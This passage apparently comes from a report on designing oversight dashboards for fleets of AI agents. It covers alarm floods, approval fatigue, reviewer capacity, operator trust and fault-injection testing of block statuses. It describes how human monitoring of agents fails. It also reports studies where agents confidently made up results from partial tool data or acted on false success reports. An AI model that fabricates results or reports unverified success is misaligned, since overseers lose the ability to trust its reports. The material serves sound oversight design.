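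A *delay* holds the alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time. This works well for a ledger connection that often drops for a few seconds. But a two-minute delay would hide a block that keeps lapsing for a minute at a time, so the dashboard still needs its count of restored blocks.

*Grouping* combines related alarms, usually by cause or by priority. The students in Louisiana responded faster at 20 alarms per ten minutes when the screen grouped alarms by priority. Although 80% of the professionals preferred the grouped screen, they gained less from it, possibly because they had fewer urgent alarms to find. Only 5% of their alarms were high priority, so they saw one or two urgent alarms even at 30 alarms per ten minutes, while the students saw about three at ten alarms per ten minutes.

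Grouping alarms can also hide a new problem. An operator who has acknowledged "Gateway fault: 12 agents" may not notice when the number becomes 13, even if the thirteenth agent has a different and more serious fault. The alarm should sound again when a fault with a different cause or a higher priority joins the group.

Operators use alarm *priorities* to decide what to deal with first. The standards suggest making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. According to the Energy Institute, the actual split in industry was closer to 25%, 40% and 35%. When about a third of alarms are high priority, the label does little to help operators choose between them.

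Priorities work by making low-priority alarms wait. Under pressure, the Louisiana operators kept up their speed on high and medium alarms by spending less time on low ones. This is sensible if the priorities are right, but an urgent alarm wrongly labelled low priority may wait until it is too late. On an agent dashboard, an alarm's priority, like the interval between checks, should depend on how much harm the agent could do. It should also depend on how soon the operator has to act.

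The most powerful remedy is *suppression by plant state*, which silences alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current condition, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that has been shut down. Reising and Montgomery concluded that plants would need methods like this to stay within the limit during upsets. According to exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of alarms that adapt to the state of the operation as one factor in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

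Suppressing alarms is dangerous if the system is wrong about the state of what it monitors. The obvious mistake is to silence an AI agent's alarms because somebody has ordered it to stop. If the stop fails, the dashboard will hide the evidence of the failure. The dashboard should suppress these alarms only after an independent check has verified the stop, and restore them as soon as that verification expires. Operators can also hide a single alarm temporarily, which engineers call *shelving*. Shelving must have a time limit, since people easily forget hidden alarms.

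### An example with 200 agents

Suppose one operator supervises 200 agents, and automatic rules block each agent three times an hour on average. That makes 600 blocks an hour. If the dashboard sounds an alarm for every block, the operator gets

200 × 3 / 6 = 100 alarms per ten minutes,

ten times the rate at which a flood starts. Even at the 19 seconds per alarm that the Louisiana professionals managed at their slowest rate, this would be more than half an hour of work every ten minutes.

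Suppose an independent check confirms 99% of the blocks within the time limit, and the dashboard sounds an alarm only for the rest. The operator then gets one alarm every ten minutes, about the recommended limit for normal operation.

The 1% may be hard to achieve. With the earlier illustrative error rates for a single check, 2.9% of blocks stay unconfirmed, which gives about three alarms per ten minutes. If each takes four minutes to handle, the operator can't keep up. About two thirds of these alarms would be for blocks that had really failed, so the company would do better to make its blocks more reliable than to hide the alarms. It could also repeat an inconclusive check before the time limit passes, which would remove many alarms without reducing safety.

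An average alarm rate can hide periods with too many alarms. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the level at which it would have to act, but a timeline of the same data shows long periods with far too many. On the agent dashboard, if blocks fail independently at an average of one per ten minutes, three or more alarms will arrive in about 8% of ten-minute periods. More than ten in one period would almost never occur by chance, so a flood on this dashboard would nearly always have a common cause.

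The most obvious common cause is a failure of the checking service. Suppose each of the 200 agents has one block in force, and the service checks them all in one batch. If the service fails, all the confirmations expire at once and every status becomes unknown, which sets off 200 alarms. Spreading the checks over an hour would still produce about 33 alarms every ten minutes, slightly more than the rate at which professionals in Louisiana fell behind.

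These 200 alarms have the same cause and need the same response, so the screen should replace them with one: "Checking service down since 14:02. Blocks on 200 agents can't be confirmed." Each agent's own label should still change to "Unknown", because that is what the evidence supports.

The dashboard can detect the common cause in two ways. The checking service can send a regular signal, and the dashboard can raise the alarm when the signal stops. This identifies the fault precisely but misses faults that leave the signal running. The dashboard can also raise the alarm when many statuses become unknown for the same reason, say more than ten within a minute. This would catch an expired ledger password, for example, even if the service were still sending its signal.

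The single outage alarm must not include cases where an agent's behavior contradicts its commanded state. If the payment provider reports a refund from a blocked agent during the outage, that report needs its own alarm because the operator has to respond to it differently.

The combined alarm also deserves a high priority. If 2% of blocks fail, about 12 of the 600 new blocks each hour will fail unnoticed. The company should decide in advance how the operator will respond, such as by pausing every agent that can move money until the checks resume. When the service comes back, the dashboard should check all the blocks again and raise separate alarms for those it still can't confirm.

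### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts use up the same attention as alarms. People who get too many may start approving them without much thought, which researchers call approval fatigue.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably safe. But the company also had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

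Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although the people who get through 50 requests may be the ones who click fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer automation, and the testers weren't risking their own work. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company would need a good reason to rely on routine approvals alone.

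Records of real work show a slower change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

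The agents' code may have improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, also found less sign of carelessness than one might expect. It measured the comments' vocabulary and technical detail, among other things, and found no steady decline. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments were about as informative as before.

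Some users avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. User review played a part in 105, and in 80 of those the user had switched to approving everything automatically. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

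### What better decisions cost

People make better decisions with more evidence, but they need more time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, often because of something the agent had done several steps earlier.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Median time per decision |
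|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24% | 33 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. The fuller displays clearly helped overall, but they roughly doubled the time per decision, and reviewers still approved about a quarter or more of the unsafe actions.

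Asking for approval less often doesn't necessarily improve the decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action individually. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for different kinds of action.

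The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants who wrote rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed each action. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the other group. It isn't clear why. People who have written rules may assume that any action that gets past the rules is acceptable, but the study can't establish this, and some participants in the rules group weren't randomly assigned.

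### Treating human review as a limited capacity

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the basic constraint in one line. If *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, then real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Suppose the 200 agents each ask for approval ten times an hour. At 33 seconds per decision, each hour's 2,000 requests would take over 18 hours to review, so the company would need 19 people doing nothing else. At 16 seconds, it would need about nine. A company that hires nine people has in effect chosen the quicker and worse kind of review, regardless of its policy. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices that quicker review is worse. When a promotion leaves examiners less time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

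Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, goes further and argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. The study used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A language model gave each a risk score, and a guard program either allowed the action or sent it to a simulated reviewer. After *n* reviews, the chance that the reviewer judged a dangerous action correctly was

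*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, right half the time by the 50th, and right only 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if the reviewer saw everything |
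|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything for review was worse than sending about two thirds, but Turan acknowledges that this follows largely from the formula. The simulated reviewer never recovers with a break, and one person decided which actions counted as dangerous. The model also greatly overestimates fresh reviewers, starting them at a 100% catch rate, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The argument is plausible, but the percentages are too unreliable to guide staffing.

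Waiting time is easier to calculate. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats requests for human attention as a queue. If they arrive faster than people can answer them, the expected wait grows without limit. The wait can also become too long well before that point. For one operator, with alarms arriving at random and handling times that vary widely, the standard formula for the average wait is

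*W* = (*a* / *s*) / (*s* − *a*),

where *a* is the number of alarms arriving per minute and *s* the number the operator can handle per minute. If an alarm takes four minutes on average, *s* is 0.25. With one alarm every ten minutes, the average wait is under three minutes. With two, it is 16 minutes, even though the operator is busy only 80% of the time. With three, the queue never stops growing.

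SARC compares this wait with the time available to undo the action. If the payment provider can recall a refund only within ten minutes, an average wait of 16 minutes makes the human check nearly useless. SARC requires the system to deny an action if nobody can answer in time. The equivalent for an unconfirmed block would be to pause the agent automatically if the operator hasn't responded within the limit.

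A company can also adjust the work to what its reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding people. Choosing more accurately which work needs review can also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second was better at indicating where it might be wrong.

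Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting the alert threshold to how busy the operator is. Their example is a submarine, where a sailor has to watch for cyberattacks while doing other work. When the crew is busy, the system would hold back low-value alerts. It would separately estimate the danger of an attack and lower the threshold when that danger rose, so a busy crew would still see the alerts most likely to matter. They haven't tested the idea, and they recognise that it could encourage operators to accept whatever the system decides. To counter this, they would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly make the operator review a sample.

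## How status displays shape operator trust

When a dashboard raises few alarms, its operator spends most of the day looking at statuses that show no problem. How much the operator relies on those statuses matters as much as how quickly they respond to an alarm. Most experiments on this reliance are laboratory studies of other kinds of automation, usually with students. Studies of people overseeing AI are newer, and none seems to have directly compared the labels "requested" and "verified".

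### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people depend on automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from behaviour, since someone may trust a system but have no time to use it. Behaviour is what matters for a dashboard, so *calibrated trust* here means relying on a system only as much as its reliability justifies, and no less.

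Overreliance means depending on a system more than its performance justifies. In one of Lee and See's examples, the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Disuse* is the opposite error, in which people reject automation that would have helped them, as operators in some paper mills did with automatic controllers. An operator who calls the payment provider after every verified block makes the same mistake.

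Automation bias is narrower than overreliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. An operator who sees only the word "Blocked" may rely on it too much, but has nothing in view that contradicts it. An operator who still assumes that refunds are blocked when the same screen lists two new ones is showing automation bias. Better evidence on the screen helps with overreliance but may not be enough to overcome automation bias.

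Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too coarse. Trust has poor *resolution* if it barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot. It has poor *specificity* if it attaches to the whole system and not to a particular function or moment. An operator whose trust has good resolution would trust a verified block much more than one that has only been requested. With good specificity, the operator would trust the ledger check for refunds without assuming that it also covers email. A dashboard that shows "Blocked" in all these cases doesn't give the operator the information to make either distinction.

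Gaube and colleagues want people who oversee AI to strike a similar balance by intervening when its output is wrong and trusting it when it works well. They treat this as more demanding than noticing errors or taking over after a failure.

### False alarms and missed failures

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested that people's trust in a warning system may have two parts. *Compliance* is acting when a warning appears, and *reliance* is not taking precautions when no warning appears. Participants in the experiment didn't make the best use of the warnings, whether or not the warnings were valid. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later developed the distinction into a general account of how people respond to warnings.

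False alarms should reduce compliance, because they give people a reason to doubt the next warning. Missed failures should reduce reliance on silence, since people then have reason to keep watching for themselves. On the refund dashboard, "Verified" is equivalent to silence because it means the operator doesn't need to act. A working block shown as "Unknown" resembles a false alarm, and a failed block shown as "Verified" is a missed failure.

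Early results roughly fitted this account. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems with an automated aid. False alarms from an unreliable aid were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants were watching the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

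*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared the eye movements of four groups: one with no aid, one with a perfect aid, and two with aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Frequent false alarms made participants look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect expected only from misses. However, the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

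Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault. The researchers told students with an unreliable aid which kind of error to expect.

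| Group | What the aid did in 80 trials | Average time to report a fault | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | Announced all 40 faults | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | Announced all 40 faults and raised 32 false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | Announced 8 faults and missed 32 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

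The detection score, d′, measures how well people distinguished faults from normal readings. On both measures, students did worse with the aid that raised false alarms than with no aid. The aid that missed most faults made no significant difference.

When the aid that missed faults did announce one, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid, so misses hadn't reduced their compliance. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first.

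In the joystick task, false alarms reduced reliance on the aid's silence as well as compliance with its alarms, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students held the target in the seconds before any alarm. The aid that raised false alarms never missed a fault, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. They evidently looked anyway, because they held the target significantly less well than students with a perfect aid.

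It isn't clear why. False alarms are easy to notice, and people may think less of the whole system because of them. The aid prone to false alarms also interrupted its users more often than the others did. But interruptions alone can't explain a further result, from students who searched blurred images for a digit. A red or green label appeared before every image, so all the students saw equally many labels. Among students whose green "no target" labels were right 90% of the time, those whose red labels were right 95% of the time relied on the green ones, but those whose red labels were right only 75% of the time showed almost no reliance on them.

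If this carries over to dashboards, a stream of groundless "Unknown" alerts would waste operators' time and also make them start to doubt "Verified", even though the evidence behind it was as good as before. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, about a third of unconfirmed blocks are working, which isn't far from the 44% of alarms that were false in the joystick experiment. Repairing an unreliable ledger connection may therefore do more for operators' trust in verified blocks than improving an already good check. But the students saw a fault in every second trial, and operators who see one failed block in fifty may react differently.

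### Graded warnings

The closest evidence on whether showing degrees of certainty helps comes from likelihood alarms, which indicate how likely a fault is. A typical one shows green for normal, yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988 and found an advantage over ordinary alarms only when people had a heavy workload. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that the 1988 study had only four participants.

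Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected 100 containers of the finished product. Half the participants had an ordinary red alarm that was right 43% of the time. The other half had a graded alarm that raised the same number of alerts but split them into red ones, which were right 88% of the time, and yellow ones, which were right 29% of the time. In each group, only some participants could check an alert by opening a picture of the container.

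When participants had no pictures to check, those with the ordinary alarm acted on about 70% of its alerts. Those with the graded alarm acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones, and made fewer wrong decisions. When participants could check, both groups made few wrong decisions, and the grading no longer improved accuracy but still saved effort. The ordinary-alarm group checked 92% of their alerts, while the graded-alarm group checked only 37% of red alerts and acted directly on the rest. The graded-alarm group also completed more orders, whether or not they could check.

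The checks in this experiment were quick and always gave the right answer, unlike a telephone call to a payment provider. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made checking harder in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* and found that the graded alarm had no benefit over the ordinary one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) also found no benefit in an air traffic task, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. But Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that the alerts in that task count as likelihood alarms, because they indicated how far apart the aircraft were.

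Adding stages to an alarm can help. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students an alarm with two, three or four stages, counting green as a stage. All three designs raised 68 alerts, which the students could not check.

| Design | Alert | Share that were real faults | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
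| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three stages | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four stages | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four stages | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with two. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, but the number of missed faults, which matters more for safety, did not fall significantly. In the three-stage design, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts were real faults. Students acted on 12 yellow alerts and had no way to tell which were real, so they probably repaired only three or four of those 15. When a label means "probably fine", people feel free to ignore it, and some of the alerts they ignore will be real faults.

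The students with four stages treated red and most amber alerts as faults and yellow ones as normal. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that they had mentally reduced the four stages to two. If so, an ordinary alarm with its threshold at the same point should work equally well. A later experiment divided 60 other people among four alarm systems, including an ordinary alarm of this kind, and the results roughly matched the prediction. People with that alarm and people with four stages both distinguished faults from normal containers better than people with the original, more sensitive alarm. The group with the less sensitive alarm also missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more.

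These results support showing degrees of certainty when the degrees lead to different actions, particularly when people are busy and checking takes little effort. They give less support for showing many levels. "Requested" and "Acknowledged" on the refund dashboard both mean "wait", so an operator will probably treat them as the same even if the screen shows them separately.

### People who oversee AI

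Software developers are among the few people who already supervise AI agents every day. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of this supervision before the agent acted, by setting limits and planning the task with it. They then monitored the agent as it ran and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some developers trusted passed tests and also treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

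A status display can affect trust at the earlier stages too. A developer who has forbidden an agent to touch a folder may watch the agent less closely, even though the setting is only a commanded state and the developer may have no evidence that it works.

In four workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grades for 82 student answers with little guidance on which grades to trust. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade wrongly, and they asked for more information about its abilities. This suggests that overseers want to know which outputs to doubt, but the workshops collected opinions and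 designs, so they don't show that such information would have helped people catch more errors.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reliable oversight takes attention, knowledge of the task and a willingness to question what the agent does. Agents produce more material than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so overseers fall back on quick judgements. As overseers do less of the work, they also lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later agents on the decisions of tired overseers, which would reinforce the problem.

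Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The two papers also aren't entirely independent, because Passi co-wrote the interview study too. The argument about lost skill seems strongest for long-term use, which few studies of agents have covered yet. Mitchell and colleagues don't think the decline is inevitable. They recommend interfaces that make people stop and think at important points, and they want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their expertise.

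A dashboard that reliably verifies blocks spares the operator a great deal of checking, but it also takes away their practice at it. An operator who hasn't opened the ledger for six months may not know what to look for when the status changes to "Contradicted".

An experiment on spoken alerts is more encouraging about how much people can work out for themselves. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones through a grid of 24 changing numbers. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems, some of which participants had learned about beforehand. One voice assistant described every problem in full, in order. The other estimated what the listener already knew and shortened its alerts to match, for example to "battery low" for someone who expected trouble with drone 3's battery.

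Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. When using the second assistant, they also detected more problems, and sooner, without reporting a higher mental workload. That assistant chose which problems to mention as well as how briefly to describe them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shorter wording alone.

A dashboard should not shorten "block requested, effect not checked" to "Blocked". Shortening worked because listeners had the right knowledge to fill in what was left out. Operators know that blocks nearly always work, so they would probably read "Blocked" as "block requested, and it worked". A dashboard can leave out the name of an agent that the operator is already looking at, but it should keep the words that distinguish an order from its effect.

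### Whether separate labels calibrate trust

The case for showing "requested" and "verified" separately has four premises:

1. A single "Blocked" label covers blocks with very different chances of having failed.
2. Operators who see separate labels understand what each one means.
3. They then rely less on a requested block than on a verified one.
4. The difference in their reliance roughly matches the difference in risk.

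If all four are true, separate labels bring operators' trust closer to how reliable each block is.

If the independent check is any good, it is hard to dispute that requested and verified blocks carry different risks. With the illustrative rates used earlier, about 1 in 50 requested blocks fails, compared with about 1 in 970 verified ones, so an operator who trusts both equally must be wrong about at least one of them.

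It is less certain whether operators understand the labels. Participants in the chemical plant experiments first practised on 60 or 100 containers and heard a sound after every wrong decision. Operators rarely get such feedback, because a failed block may look like a working one until a customer or an accountant notices that money is missing. "Acknowledged" is particularly easy to misread as confirmation that the order took effect. "Order accepted, effect not yet checked" should help, though nobody appears to have tested it.

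The graded warnings support the claim that people respond differently to different levels of certainty, but trust may not be the reason. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that research has not shown that trust links a system's reliability to people's behaviour. This is a much bigger problem for theories of trust than for dashboard designers, who need operators to behave appropriately however they feel about the system.

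The last premise is the weakest. The yellow and red alerts in the chemical plant were right 29% and 88% of the time, a difference that is easy to notice. A requested block and a verified one both probably work, with chances of 98% and 99.9%. People who adjust their behaviour to rough probabilities could easily treat both as safe.

Whether a block is verified or only requested affects what an operator should do. If checking a block by hand takes four minutes, an operator who checks requested blocks will find a failure about every 200 minutes, while one who checks verified blocks will find one about every 65 hours. Checking by hand is therefore worthwhile for requested blocks when the agent can move a lot of money, but rarely for verified ones. Few people would work this out during an incident, so the screen should state the action as well as the status, for example "Pause the payment queue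 if this isn't verified by 10:06".

In the TaskVM experiment, the closest thing to a direct test with AI agents, showing desired and observed values separately didn't make people more successful at intervening. This is a reason not to assume that operators will make better decisions just because the information is on the screen, though it isn't strong evidence against separate labels.

### The danger of a reassuring label

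A natural objection is that "Verified" will make operators careless because it sounds final, while a vague "Blocked" leaves some of them uneasy enough to check the ledger. The developers who treated passed tests as a guarantee relied on a real check but expected too much of it.

An older experiment partly supports the objection. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), Maltz and Meyer showed people a green "safe" cue or a red "danger" cue before each set of numbers. With practice, participants learned to ignore cues that were usually wrong and rely only on highly valid ones. Yet the mere presence of cues changed their willingness to take risks. A label can therefore affect people's caution even when they have judged its accuracy correctly.

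How much harm this does depends on the check. Suppose again that 2,000 of 100,000 blocks fail. If a vague label leaves operators uneasy, and they recheck half of all blocks by hand and always recognise a failure, 1,000 failed blocks go unnoticed. With a "Verified" label, suppose complacent operators never recheck a verified block but receive an alert for each unconfirmed one.

| Label and check | Alerts that operators follow up | Failed blocks nobody notices |
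|---|---|---|
| Vague label, half of all blocks rechecked by hand | No alerts | 1,000 |
| "Verified", from a check that wrongly confirms 5% of failed blocks | All | 100 |
| "Verified", from the same check | Half | 1,050 |
| "Verified", from a check that wrongly confirms 90% of failed blocks | All | 1,800 |

If the check is good and operators answer the alerts, only a tenth as many failures go unnoticed, even when operators are completely complacent about verified blocks. The advantage disappears if they ignore half the alerts, which is another reason to avoid false alerts. If the check is as weak as a one-minute look at the ledger, the objection is right and the label does harm.

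The comparison favors the vague label because it assumes operators recheck half of all blocks, which hardly any company could do. If operators rechecked only one block in ten, 1,800 failures would go unnoticed, as many as with the weak check. So the objection is a good reason to withhold the word "Verified" until a check has been shown to be reliable, but not to hide the difference between an order and a confirmed effect.

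Defenders of the label can also point out that its error rate, unlike an operator's vague unease, can be measured and displayed. This is an advantage, but people who know an error rate don't necessarily use it well. In the experiment with two, three or four stages, the researchers told all the students how often each kind of alert was right. Only 43% of the ordinary alarm's alerts were real, and an unnecessary repair lost as many points as a missed fault, so students with that alarm would have lost the fewest points by ignoring all 68 alerts. That would have meant about 29 wrong decisions. They acted on 38 of the alerts, which leads to about 35 wrong decisions.

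Students whose alarm had four stages acted on nearly all the alerts that were probably real and almost none of the others. By the same calculation, they made about 18 wrong decisions, fewer than any strategy could have achieved with the ordinary alarm. Dividing the alerts into groups that called for different actions helped them more than knowing an overall error rate did. A dashboard line reading "Wrong about 1 time in 970" next to every verified block may help little, and operators could come to see it as one more reassurance.

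A single rate would also hide differences between situations, since the same check gives wrong confirmations far more often in an emergency where fewer blocks work. Lee and See's idea of specificity suggests showing separate rates for the kinds of block that differ most, with the number of tests for each, on a page linked from the label. The label can keep the more modest wording "Refunds blocked, checked at 10:05:10", so that an operator reading it at noon can question whether it is still true.

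## Testing whether a dashboard tells the truth

A company can state a dashboard's error rate only if somebody has measured it. Waiting for blocks to fail on their own would take too long. If 2% of blocks fail, the company would have to issue about 15,000 blocks to see 300 failures, and it might never learn of some of them. Testers can instead use *fault injection*, which means deliberately causing failures in a safe environment and recording how the system responds. Researchers have recently done this with AI agents and their tools. None of the studies discussed here tested a dashboard, so the procedure adapts their methods.

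### Making blocks fail on purpose

For the refund agent, the test environment needs the same gateway, queue, credential service and dashboard as the real system, but a simulated payment provider that moves no money. A script presses "Block payments", causes one fault, and records the screen until well after the last time limit. The script should record what the browser displays as well as the status on the server, since the two can differ.

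The test also needs a separate record of whether refunds could really go out. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into software that runs agents' tool calls, and judged the results from a record at the target system, not from the software's own log. In one test, the software crashed after an action had taken effect but before logging the result. A version that didn't check the target afterwards couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 trials, while a version that did check always could. A tester who relied on the software's log couldn't have determined it either.

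An empty ledger is weak evidence that refunds are blocked, so the script should attempt refunds through every route every few seconds. The simulated provider should log these attempts separately from the ledger that the dashboard reads. Otherwise the test would be unrealistically easy, since a real agent might attempt only one refund in ten minutes.

With the statuses and time limits proposed earlier, and an order at 10:00:00, the basic tests are:

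| Fault | How the tester causes it | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost order | Discard the order before any component receives it | "Requested" for 5 seconds, then "Unknown"; "Contradicted" once a test refund goes through |
| Late enforcement | Make the provider accept revoked keys for 8 minutes instead of 5 | "Acknowledged", then "Contradicted" when a test refund goes through at 10:05:10; "Verified" only after a successful check later than 10:08 |
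| Failed checker | Shut down the checking service | "Acknowledged", then "Unknown" from 10:06 |
| Stale data | Make the provider answer ledger queries with data from 09:55 | "Acknowledged", then "Unknown" from 10:06, or "Contradicted" if a test refund goes through |
| Partial block | Leave the queue's key valid | "Acknowledged", then "Contradicted" when the queue's test refund goes through |
| Lapsed block | Make the queue's key valid again at 10:20 | "Verified" until the next check at 10:30:10, then "Contradicted" |

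The tester should run the failed-checker and stale-data tests both with blocks that work and with blocks that don't. A dashboard that shows "Verified" without usable evidence is wrong even when the block works.

In a more deceptive version of a lost order, the gateway accepts the order and then ignores it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of fault, using a tool for changing airline reservations that reported success but left the reservation unchanged. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on as if the change had been made. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27 it saw the reservation only after relying on the false report, and in 17 it had seen it before relying on the report.

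These failures need different repairs. A dashboard that never received the evidence needs another check, while one that received it and still showed "Verified" needs better rules. Testers should therefore record when each piece of evidence reached the dashboard as well as when the status changed. They also have to decide what counts as evidence. He and colleagues accept an observation as contradicting a false report only if it meets five conditions:

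- Its source is at least as authoritative as the report.
- It concerns the same record.
- It concerns the same request.
- The injected fault hasn't altered the information behind it.
- It is sufficient to contradict the report.

A refund by another agent would fail the second condition, and one made before the order would fail the third.

Outages are the easiest faults to cause, but also the easiest to notice. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents tended to report the failure honestly when a tool refused outright, but when a tool returned partial data, they confidently made up a result in up to 38% of runs. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found that retrying after timeouts raised their weakest agent's success rate from as little as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they tried. These findings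 apply most directly to dashboards that use a language model for their checks, but ordinary software can also overlook an old reply much more easily than a missing one, unless it is programmed to check the date.

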